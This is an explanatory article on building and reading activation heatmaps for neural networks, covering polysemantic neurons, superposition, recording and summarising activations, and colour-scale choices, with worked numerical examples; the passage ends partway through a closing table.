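# Activation heatmaps and the highlighting of polysemantic neurons

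## Neurons, activations and polysemanticity

An activation heatmap is a coloured grid, or a passage of coloured text, that shows how strongly the units of a neural network respond to different inputs. Researchers use heatmaps to look for units that respond to one thing a person can name, such as French text or dog faces. Many units, however, respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic, by analogy with words that have several meanings. A reader cannot tell from a bright cell in such a unit's column which of those things the input contained.

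### Layers, neurons and activations

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, with one number from each neuron. The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes the sum 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

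Recording many neurons on many inputs gives an activation matrix, a table with inputs (or groups of inputs) as rows, neurons as columns and activations as entries. A heatmap colours each entry according to its size.

In published heatmaps, the word "neuron" refers to three different objects. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token from layer to layer. Each layer reads this running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Each layer includes a feed-forward block, or MLP, which turns the vector into a longer list of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit and maps the list back to the original width. "Neuron" usually means one of these hidden units. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) lists 3,072 of them in each of the 12 layers of GPT-2,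 an early language model, and 28,672 in each of the 80 layers of LLaMA-2-70B.

Other displays use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream. In image networks, the column is usually a channel, which is one detector that the network applies at every position of the image. A channel outputs a map of numbers, so each cell can only show a one-number summary of that map. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree about the term, and that some use "neuron" only for a single position in the map. It is safest to reserve "neuron" for the MLP hidden unit and to call channels and residual-stream coordinates by their own names.

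### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts, where a concept is any property of inputs that a person can name. The standard example is channel 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To look for a hidden common property, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until the channel responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared property. The introductory site AISafety.info explains that if the channel responded to "sleekness", pictures of snakes and ferrets would activate it too. According to the site, researchers who ran experiments of this kind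 found that only cats and cars did.

Polysemanticity makes weights harder to interpret, as well as columns harder to label. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight governs 25 possible connections between concepts, which nobody can study individually.

The leading explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to this hypothesis, there are far more useful concepts for a network to represent than it has neurons, and most concepts are absent from most inputs. Training then assigns each concept a direction (a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer), and the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of others, but the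 interference does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to pass five artificial concepts through two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the concepts occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored additional concepts along overlapping directions. This proves that superposition can happen, but it doesn't establish how much of the polysemanticity in large trained networks superposition accounts for. The researchers write that it is very unclear what to generalize to real networks.

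*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, notes that a layer in superposition, which stores more concepts than it has neurons, must have polysemantic neurons, but that polysemantic neurons do not prove a layer is in superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, treating superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Several other causes have been proposed.

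Chance is one cause of polysemanticity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every concept. The random initial weights may happen to associate two concepts with the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the association.

A neuron that seems polysemantic because it activates for both a lender and a riverside may simply be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa tested this on 407 ambiguous words in nine models. Activations were more similar between sentences that used the same word in different senses than between sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words. About 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form. The text was chosen for its ambiguous words, so this figure overstates the problem for ordinary text, and a deliberately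 cautious correction removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2. Even so, seeing "bank" in two rows of a heatmap is weak evidence that the neuron represents two concepts.

A neuron may also take part in a calculation that combines natural quantities. For example, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a network that has to multiply x and y can use some neurons that respond to x + y. An analyst who varies x and y separately will find that such a neuron responds to both.

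Whenever an analyst labels a neuron polysemantic, there is some risk that it responds to a single concept the analyst does not recognise. A neuron that tracked entropy would respond both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, and someone who knew no thermodynamics would record two unrelated triggers. Similarly, Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. They now regard these units as simple detectors that help to find the boundaries of objects, especially against a blurred background.

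### Two neurons and three concepts

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its inputs can contain three concepts. Concept A on its own produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (0.71, 0.71) and C produces (0, 1), where 0.71 is 1/√2 rounded. The heatmap has three rows and two columns, with darker cells for higher activations:

| Concept in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | ████ 1.00 | ░░░░ 0.00 |
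| B | ▓▓▓▓ 0.71 | ▓▓▓▓ 0.71 |
| C | ░░░░ 0.00 | ████ 1.00 |

Neuron 1 responds strongly to concepts A and B, and neuron 2 to B and C, so both are polysemantic. A dark cell in either column could therefore indicate either of two concepts. If each input contains only one concept, the reader can identify it from the whole row: activity in neuron 1 alone means A, activity in neuron 2 alone means C, and equal activity in both means B.

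When A and C occur together, their contributions add up if concepts are directions, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues assume. The layer then outputs (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). An input that contains only B, at 1.41 times its usual strength, also gives (1, 1). Because the numbers are the same, the two rows would have the same colours under any colour scale.

The algebra shows how general the problem is. Write a, b and c for the strengths of the three concepts. Then

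neuron 1 = a + 0.71b

neuron 2 = c + 0.71b

which is two equations in three unknowns. For the row (1, 1), any b from 0 to 1.41 will do, with a and c both equal to 1 − 0.71b. Mixtures of all three concepts fit as well as the two pure explanations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give a more extreme case. They place three concepts at angles of 120° in a plane. When all three are present at equal strength the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the output for an input with none of them, and no method of reading the activations can recover the difference.

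Knowledge from outside the grid helps. If A and C each occur in 1% of inputs, independently of each other, they occur together in only one input in 10,000, so a strong B is the better guess unless B is rarely that strong. Sometimes reading the input is enough to decide. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a hypothetical set of 100 neurons that each represent one property of Python code and one of romance novels. Anyone who could see the text would know which property to consider.

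### The choice of axes

Each column of a heatmap is one axis of the layer's activation space, and other axes are possible. Turn the axes of the example by 45° and describe the layer by two new coordinates, u = 0.71 × (neuron 1 + neuron 2) and v = 0.71 × (neuron 2 − neuron 1):

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
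| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A and C together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| B at 1.41 times its strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 |

This change of basis alters both columns but loses no information, since turning the axes back restores the original numbers. Column u responds to all three concepts, while v does not respond to B and gives A and C opposite signs. The confusion between "A and C" and "strong B" remains whatever the choice of axes, because it comes from fitting three directions into two dimensions.

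Without B, A and C each have their own neuron in the original columns, while u and v each respond to both A and C. The choice of axes is the only source of this polysemanticity, and two concepts at right angles stay at right angles however polysemantic the columns look. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions, which rotation does not change, and by whether some decoder can still recover the concepts.

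One reason to study single neurons in an MLP is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes before it changes what the network computes. Suppose the sums for two neurons are (1, −1) before the function. ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45°, the sums become (0, −1.41), ReLU turns them into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0). Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them. In their view, a privileged basis is necessary for asking what a single neuron means but doesn't guarantee a clean answer.

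The choice of nonlinear function affects how concepts line up with neurons, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, persist. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes work in which switching to the softmax linear unit increased the number of monosemantic neurons (neurons with one concept each) but made other neurons harder to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models as often extremely polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites examples from the image classifier ResNet50, where one unit responds to lipstick and wild boars and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Round dials might explain why the second unit responds to both clocks and locks, but probably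 not why it also responds to birds.

There is less reason to treat individual residual-stream coordinates as meaningful units than there is for neurons. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix to match leaves the model's function unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* on a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing a normalization step that depended slightly on the axes. The model's prediction error barely changed.

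Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in practice, although in theory none should. In a typical layer of the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They suspect the cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately, but do not claim to have proved it. A follow-up post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, explains why Adam is a plausible cause. Rotating a network's parameters, training it and rotating back yields the same model under plain stochastic gradient descent but a different one under Adam. These coordinates can appear as a few very bright columns on a heatmap of the residual stream, but their brightness is no reason to assign concepts to them.

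Anyone who builds an activation heatmap has to make the pattern of activation visible and warn readers about columns that have no single meaning. Visibility depends on the choice of inputs, how they are summarised and the colour scale. The warning requires a method for finding polysemantic neurons and a way to mark them. Alternatively, the builder can replace the columns, for instance with the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units out of a much larger set.

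## Building a grid of activations

To build a heatmap, a researcher runs a trained network on a reference dataset, a set of inputs collected for the display, and records the neurons' activations. The recording has four dimensions: inputs, positions within each input, layers and neurons. A heatmap shows only two, so the researcher has to select from, group or summarise the others, and every choice changes which patterns a reader can see.

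### Choosing what to record

In an older language model such as GPT-2, a neuron's activation comes from a single weighted sum. Most current models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula for the Llama family of models:

MLP(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

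Here h is the residual-stream vector at one token after normalization, each W is a matrix of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose one neuron has a gate sum of 2.0 and an up sum of −0.5. SiLU turns 2.0 into 1.76, and the product is −0.88. The same cell would be strongly positive in a heatmap of the gate alone and negative in a heatmap of the product. The product is the better default because W_down passes it on to the rest of the model, but the caption should state which number the cells contain.

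*DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting polysemantic neurons, records activations at a different point. It treats the outputs of W_down as the neurons in two small language models. Each output is a weighted sum over all the hidden units, so a column for one output is not comparable with a column for one hidden unit.

Software can add to the confusion. *OLMo3*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used model library, describes an option that returns the model's "hidden states", which are residual-stream vectors, one set for the initial embeddings and one for each layer. To record MLP neuron activations, a user has to attach extra code inside the MLP blocks.

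Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), illustrates how much data is involved. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists 32 layers, and the configuration documented by Hugging Face lists 11,008 MLP neurons per layer, for a total of 352,256 neurons. Recording their activations on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each produces about 180 billion numbers, or 361 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

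Recording fewer layers saves space. In *ACTIVIS*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) describe a visualization system they built for engineers at Facebook. Its users typically cared about only a few points in a model, such as the last hidden layer, so ActiVis computes activations in advance only for points the model's developer lists. Users can add others later.

Another way is to sample positions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million images through InceptionV1 and kept the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. The display can only show activations that occur in the sampled data. Any heatmap has the same limit, so a neuron that responds to Korean looks inactive if the reference dataset contains no Korean.

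A researcher can also summarise activations while the model runs, keeping a running total, maximum or count for each neuron and discarding the individual values. This saves storage, but the researcher can't go back and examine the activations for a single input. With text, the researcher also has to exclude padding, the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long.

### Choosing the two axes

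Four pairs of axes are common:

| Rows | Columns | Question the grid helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Neurons of one layer | Which inputs produce similar patterns, and which differ from the rest of their class? |
| Classes or other groups | Neurons of one layer | Which neurons respond more to one group than to others? |
| Layers | Neurons or residual-stream coordinates | How does activity change with depth? |
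| Positions in one text | Neurons of one layer | At which words does each neuron respond? |

The first two pairs need one number per input, so they combine a neuron's activations across positions, which can hide what the neuron does. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) shows a heatmap of a neuron whose activation tracks the position of words in a sentence, with blue for negative values and red for positive ones. Averaging its activations over each sentence would partly cancel the positive and negative values, and the neuron could look unresponsive. A positions-by-neurons grid keeps the pattern but covers only one text at a time.

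Some grids have no neuron axis. *InTraVisTo* (2025) presents a tool that puts layers on one axis and positions on the other. Each cell contains the token that the tool decodes from the residual stream at that point, and its colour shows either the token's probability or, optionally, how uncertain the model's prediction is. This grid helps show when a prediction forms, but it contains no information about individual neurons.

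### Columns that line up across layers, and columns that do not

In a layers-by-neurons grid of MLP units, a vertical stripe through several layers means nothing, because the numbering within each layer is arbitrary. Neuron 500 of layer 7 and neuron 500 of layer 8 share a column but have no other connection. Swapping neurons 500 and 900 within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the heatmap but not the model's output, because W_down sums the contributions of all the neurons and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

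A neuron's label needs to include its layer as well as its number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses labels such as L20/N7483+, which give the layer, the neuron and the sign of the activation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), which studies neurons that several models share, lists each one by model, layer and unit number.

Readers can still compare the rows of such a grid. Sorting each row separately from highest to lowest activation lets them see whether a layer has a few strong neurons or many weak ones, and makes them less likely to treat each column as a unit.

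Coordinates of the residual stream line up across layers because every layer adds its output to the same vector. If an early layer writes a large value to coordinate 500, the value stays there until a later layer cancels it. Sun and colleagues traced this for massive activations, extreme values that occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, the MLP of layer 7 introduces the extreme values and the MLPs of layers 35 and 36 remove them. The attention and MLP blocks in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. On a layers-by-coordinates heatmap, a massive activation would appear as a bright vertical stripe through most of the network.

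*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. Removing the connections that carry the residual stream forward largely stopped massive activations from spreading to later layers, though they still appeared in early ones.

These stripes are real, but they carry little information about the input. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes them as nearly constant values that appear in the same few coordinates on every input, mostly at the first token or at a delimiter. They can easily distort an average. If a coordinate has the value 1,000 at the first of 100 tokens and 1 at the other 99, its mean is 10.99, but only 1 without the first token. Anyone who averages over positions should usually leave out the first token and say so in the caption. The values still matter to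 the model, which collapses if even the largest few are set to zero.

### Rows for inputs and groups in ActiVis

ActiVis is the best-documented design for comparing inputs and groups of inputs. Each column of its grid is a neuron in the chosen layer, and each row is a single input or a group. The cells are circles, with darker circles for higher activations. By default there is one group per class, and users can define others from any property of the data, such as questions that contain the word "Where" or records with an age above 20. A group's row shows the average activations of its members, so a user can place a puzzling input beneath the average of its class.

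Kahng and colleagues compute all the group rows with one matrix product. Let A be the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Let S be a matrix with one row per input and one column per group, where an entry is 1 if the input belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The product SᵀA, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped, contains the total activation of each neuron over each group. Dividing each row by the size of its group gives the averages.

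Take one input of code and two in French, recorded on two neurons:

| Input | In "code" | In "French" | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are (0.9, 0.6) for code and (0.2, 0) for French. Dividing by the group sizes, 1 and 2, gives the rows (0.9, 0.6) and (0.1, 0). Without the division, large groups would look more active because they are large. An input can belong to several groups, since the columns of S are independent. Computing time is proportional to the number of inputs and roughly equals the time it takes to test the model. Kahng and colleagues tried datasets of up to 5 million training examples.

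The same two neurons, with two more neurons and one more class, make a small matrix of class means that will serve as an example from here on:

| Class | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 |
| French | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 41 |
| Sport | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 |

Neuron n1 responds mainly to code. Neuron n2 responds equally to code and sport, so it is a candidate polysemantic neuron. Neuron n3 responds weakly and equally to all three classes. Neuron n4 responds strongly to all three, which will cause problems when it shares a colour scale with the others.

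Kahng and colleagues illustrate the value of single-input rows with an imaginary user who studies a question classifier. The classifier mislabels many questions about numbers as requests for descriptions. She adds two correctly classified questions and two misclassified ones to the grid and sees very different patterns. The misclassified questions often begin with "What is", like most requests for a description. When she groups all the questions that begin this way, the group's row shows no clear pattern, which suggests that the model has not learned to tell their purposes apart.

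There is less evidence from real users. Kahng and colleagues held 60-minute sessions with three Facebook engineers and data scientists, who explored their own text classifiers and thought aloud. One noticed that texts with very different content produced similar activations and that some neurons never activated, and she decided to change the training settings. They do not report whether this improved her model. Another user found that some words he had expected to matter barely activated the layer. They also describe a model that improves after retraining, but only in a scenario based on discussions with staff. Belinkov and Glass found the same weakness across the field. Visualizations were often evaluated only with qualitative examples, and in 2018 it remained to be seen how useful they were.

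### Choosing the summary statistic

A class mean can conceal very different behaviour. Neuron n2 has a mean of 0.6 on code. If the dataset has ten inputs of code, either of these patterns would produce it:

| Activations on the ten inputs | Mean | Maximum | Share above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 on one input, 0 on nine | 0.6 | 6.0 | 10% |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |

In the first case, the neuron may respond to something much narrower than code, such as database queries, which would make the class label misleading. In the second, it responds weakly to code in general. A grid of means gives both neurons the same colour. A grid of maxima shows the first as ten times stronger than the second, while a grid of active shares ranks the second higher.

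The alternatives also have faults. The active share depends on the threshold. If "active" means above 1.0, the two shares are 10% and 0%. A maximum depends on a single input and tends to rise with the size of the group. If one input in 1,000 triggers a neuron strongly, whatever its class, a class of 100 inputs has about a 10% chance of containing such an input, while a class of 5,000 has a chance above 99%. The neuron would then seem to respond more strongly to the larger class. Using groups of equal size removes this bias. If there is room, the safest choice is to show the mean and the active share side by side.

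The ActiVis team faced the same problem. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than averages, so the team tried adding the variance and distribution of each neuron's activations. Others warned that these summaries could also mislead, because they describe neurons one at a time and can miss patterns across neurons. The team then added a scatter plot next to the grid, using t-SNE to place inputs with similar activations near each other. When the user hovers over a group's row in the grid, the plot highlights the group's members. If they form two separate clumps, the average row may not describe any typical member.

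Image networks need two summaries, one over the positions in an image and one over the images in a class. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) does both differently from ActiVis. It summarises how InceptionV1 responds to the 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each image, it first takes each channel's maximum activation over all positions. The maximum is meant to show how strongly a concept is present anywhere in the image, whereas a mean could dampen the channels that matter. A dog's ear in one corner, for example, covers few positions and would barely raise the mean.

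For the second summary, Summit counts images. For each image, it divides each channel's maximum by the total for the image, ranks the channels, and marks the top channels that together hold 3% of the total. The entry for a class and a channel is the number of images in the class for which the channel was marked. A simpler version marks a fixed number of channels per image, but this would include weak channels when one dominates and omit strong ones when many are equally active.

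An average in ActiVis measures how strongly a neuron responds to a class, and one extreme image can raise it, while a count in Summit measures how often a channel ranks among the strongest, so one extreme image adds at most 1. But ranking can leave out a neuron that distinguishes a class well. If the code row of the running matrix stands in for a single image, neuron n4 holds 40 of the total of 41.7, or 96%. The formula that Hohman and colleagues give would then mark no channel at all, while their description in words would mark n4, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between them. Under either reading, n1, the neuron that best distinguishes code, is never counted. Real layers have hundreds of channels, so a case this extreme should be rare, but a channel that is strong on every image will still take up places in the ranking.

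Summit uses the counts in its matrix to arrange classes on a map and to build a graph of the most important channels for each class, rather than drawing the matrix as a grid. The graph for tench, a fish, includes a channel that responds to hands holding fish, so the network evidently uses parts of people to recognise tench.

### Ordering the rows and columns

The numbering of MLP neurons is arbitrary, so the builder can rearrange the columns without losing anything. ActiVis lets users sort them by their average activation on one class. In one example, Kahng and colleagues sorted by the class of location questions, and the activations for two individual questions then visibly followed that class's pattern.

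Sorting by raw activation favours neurons that are high on everything. In the running matrix, sorting by code gives the order n4, n1, n2, n3. Sorting by the difference between a neuron's activation on one class and its average activation on the others is often more useful. For code, the differences are 0.8 for n1, 0.3 for n2, 0 for n3 and −0.5 for n4, so n1 comes first and n4 last.

A sorted row always fades smoothly from dark to light, even if the numbers are random, so the fade is not evidence that the neurons represent the class. The builder can sort the neurons using half of the inputs and draw the grid from the other half. If the fade still appears, the differences between neurons are stable.

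Clustering orders the whole grid at once by placing similar columns or rows next to each other. CNNVis, an earlier tool that Kahng and colleagues discuss, groups neurons by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar items. Rows can be clustered too. Belinkov and Glass describe work from around 1990 in which Jeffrey Elman clustered a small network's activations for different words and found that the words grouped into lexical categories.

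The result depends on the measure of similarity. Neurons n1, n2 and n3 are close together by ordinary distance, and n4 is far away because its values are so large. Correlation ignores the size of the values. By that measure, n2 and n4 are exact opposites (−1), n1 and n2 are moderately similar (0.5), and n3 has no correlation with anything because it never varies. Such correlations can easily arise by chance with only three rows, so clustering columns works better on many individual inputs than on a few class means.

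A column like n4 also distorts comparisons between rows. Summit sorts its list of classes by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two rows and ignores their lengths. For the code and French means in the running matrix, the similarity is 0.9997, so the two classes look almost identical. Without n4 it is 0.53. Columns like n4 are therefore worth rescaling or removing before clustering, as well as before colouring.

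### Fitting the grid to the screen

Olmo 3 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so a screen 1,920 pixels wide cannot give each neuron its own column. Each pixel column has to represent about 5.7 neurons (11,008/1,920). The same is true of the original OLMo 7B, which Hugging Face lists with the same layer width. Larger models require even more neurons per column. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists widths from 27,648 to 32,768 for six open models, or 14 to 17 neurons per pixel column.

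Plotting software has to do something with the surplus, and it may do so without telling the user. There are three main possibilities:

- **Averaging** weakens isolated responses. One neuron at 6.0 and five at 0 give a pixel value of 1.0, the same as six neurons at 1.0. Since gated neurons can be negative, values of 3 and −3 cancel to zero.
- **Taking the maximum** keeps isolated responses but exaggerates how much is active. If 5% of neurons are active at a token, independently of each other, about a quarter of the pixels will contain at least one of them and light up.
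- **Drawing one neuron per pixel and skipping the rest** leaves out 83% of the layer.

Taking the average or maximum of several neurons also creates false polysemanticity. If a pixel contains one neuron that responds to code and another that responds to French, the pixel lights up for both, and a reader may conclude that a single neuron represents two concepts. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so this can happen anywhere in the grid. Clustering the columns first reduces the problem, because the neurons that share a pixel then have similar activations.

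The first two designs of ActiVis showed too much. The first displayed every layer at once but only for a single input, so users could not compare inputs. The second gave each operation in the network its own grid, which users found overwhelming because a complex model could have close to 100 operations. In the final version, users pick a layer from a diagram of the network and see that layer's grid. Summit likewise keeps a separate matrix for each of the nine layers it covers.

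Even one layer of a language model is usually too wide for the screen, so the builder should reduce the number of columns before drawing. Showing only the 200 neurons whose class means differ most leaves more than nine pixels for each, but makes the layer seem to separate the classes better than it does, because the selection rule removes every neuron like n3. The caption should state the rule and the number of neurons left out. A scrolling grid can show every neuron, but at four pixels per neuron, a layer of Olmo 3 7B is 44,032 pixels wide, or about 23 screens.

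## Setting the colour scale and reading the grid

A colour scale converts each number in the activation matrix into a colour. Whoever makes the heatmap chooses the colours and the rule that places each activation between the two ends of the scale. By default, most plotting software puts the smallest value in the grid at one end and the largest at the other, and divides the range between them into about 256 equal steps. A single extreme value can then make every other cell look the same.

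### Choosing the colours

Activations that are never negative, such as those after ReLU, suit a sequential scale, which runs steadily from light to dark with zero at the light end. Signed activations, such as those of gated neurons and residual-stream coordinates, need a two-sided scale, with a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on each side. The two limits should be equally far from zero, so values from −2 to 6 need limits of −6 and 6. If the limits are −2 and 6 and the software puts the neutral colour halfway, at 2, a cell with zero activation is coloured as if it were negative.

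A two-sided scale is a poor choice for data without negative values. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* shows one signal in three colour scales, and the rainbow and two-sided scales hide fine detail that the sequential purple scale shows.

Rainbow scales cause more serious errors. Borland and Taylor (2007), in *Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful*, point out that people always sort grey paint chips by lightness, but they sort red, green, yellow and blue chips in different orders, some alphabetically. Readers of a rainbow heatmap therefore have to keep checking the legend to see which of two cells is higher. The colours also change unevenly. For example, neighbouring values within the green band look almost alike, but the hue changes abruptly at its edge.

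Suppose a neuron's mean activations on five classes are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the colour scale turns from green to yellow just above 0.60. The reader sees three green cells and two yellow ones, and may conclude that the neuron separates the classes into two groups, although the means are evenly spaced. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) puts the visual error from a common rainbow scale at more than 7% of the displayed range, or about 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 41.

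*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (2023), a reply to Borland and Taylor, calls avoiding rainbow colormaps dogma. According to a conference summary, designers can build rainbows without the uneven hues and erratic lightness, and can assign particular hues to key values to make a "color ruler". This might help on a heatmap with a meaningful threshold, such as the activation above which a neuron counts as active. Most activation grids have no such values, so a sequential scale remains the better default.

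Colour-vision deficiency is another reason to choose colours carefully. Crameri and colleagues estimate that it affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women worldwide, and the most common form makes red and green hard to tell apart. Borland and Taylor suggest a two-sided scale from green through grey to red, but they explicitly leave colour blindness out of their discussion. Blue and red are a safer pair. For sequential data, Crameri and colleagues list several free scales with even steps, including viridis and cividis, which also stay readable in black and white.

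Even with a good scale, readers can only estimate values from the colours. A grey cell looks lighter beside dark cells than beside light ones, and Borland and Taylor report that this effect can cause errors of up to 20% of the scale. Small gaps between the cells help, but a grid with thousands of columns has no room for them. The heatmap should always have a colour bar, and an interactive one should show the exact value when the user points at a cell.

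### Rescaling the activations

The matrix of class means from the previous section shows how much the conversion rule matters. Each cell in the table below lists the values for code, French and sport, in that order. Percentages give the position along the colour scale.

| Treatment | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw activations) | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 40, 41, 40 |
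| One linear scale, 0 to 41 | 2%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 1%, 0%, 1% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 98%, 100%, 98% |
| Standardise each column | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, −1.41, 0.71 | undefined | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |
| Clip at 1 | 90%, 10%, 10% | 60%, 0%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Logarithm of 1 + x | 17%, 3%, 3% | 13%, 0%, 13% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 99%, 100%, 99% |
| Divide by column maximum | 100%, 11%, 11% | 100%, 0%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 98%, 100%, 98% |

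On one linear scale, the columns for n1, n2 and n3 look blank beside a single dark column. The strongest response of n1 is 0.9, only about 2% of the range.

Standardising subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. For n1, the mean is 0.367 and the standard deviation is 0.377, so its value for code becomes (0.9 − 0.367)/0.377 = 1.41. This makes n1 visible, but it also makes n4 look as selective for French as n1 is for code, because dividing by the spread removes the size of the difference. Before standardising, n4 is only 2.5% higher on French than on the other classes, while n1 is nine times as high on code. With three rows, any column in which two classes tie produces the same two numbers, 1.41 and 0.71, and only their signs and order change.

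The effect on n2, the candidate polysemantic neuron, is worse. Its strongest colour falls on French, the one class it doesn't respond to, while the two classes it does respond to get mild colours. A reader could easily describe it as a neuron that detects the absence of French. The caption has to say that zero on a standardised scale means "average for this column", not "inactive". Column n3 has no spread, so the formula would divide by zero. The builder should leave that column blank or hatch it, since any colour would be arbitrary.

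One remedy for n4 is to divide by the spread across individual inputs instead of across class means. If n4 varies by about 5 across inputs, its French value becomes (41 − 40.33)/5 = 0.13, which is hardly visible.

Clipping gives every value above a limit the same colour. With a limit of 1, the first three neurons are readable and n4 is dark throughout, which correctly suggests that it is always high, but the reader can't tell whether its value is 1 or 41. Clipping also hides the difference between moderate and very strong responses, so a neuron that reaches 6.0 on a few database queries looks the same as one that reaches 1.0. A separate colour for clipped cells, outside the normal scale, at least shows which values were clipped.

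Logarithms keep the values in order and compress the large ones. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so builders usually add 1 first, and for signed data they apply the formula to the absolute value and restore the sign. Equal steps in colour then no longer stand for equal differences in activation. The result also depends on the size of the added constant relative to the activations. Multiplying the activations by 10 before adding 1 moves n1's response to code from 17% of the scale to 38%. The caption should therefore give the formula, and the colour bar should be labelled with the original activation values.

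Dividing each column by its maximum keeps zero at zero and shows n2 most clearly, with two full-strength cells and one empty cell. But it also makes the weak neuron n3 look as strong as n4. A thin strip above the grid, showing each column's maximum on a logarithmic scale, restores the difference in strength.

The right treatment depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Treatment |
|---|---|
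| Are any neurons or coordinates far larger than the rest? | One logarithmic scale for the whole grid |
| How do ordinary neurons compare in strength? | One linear scale, clipped at a stated limit |
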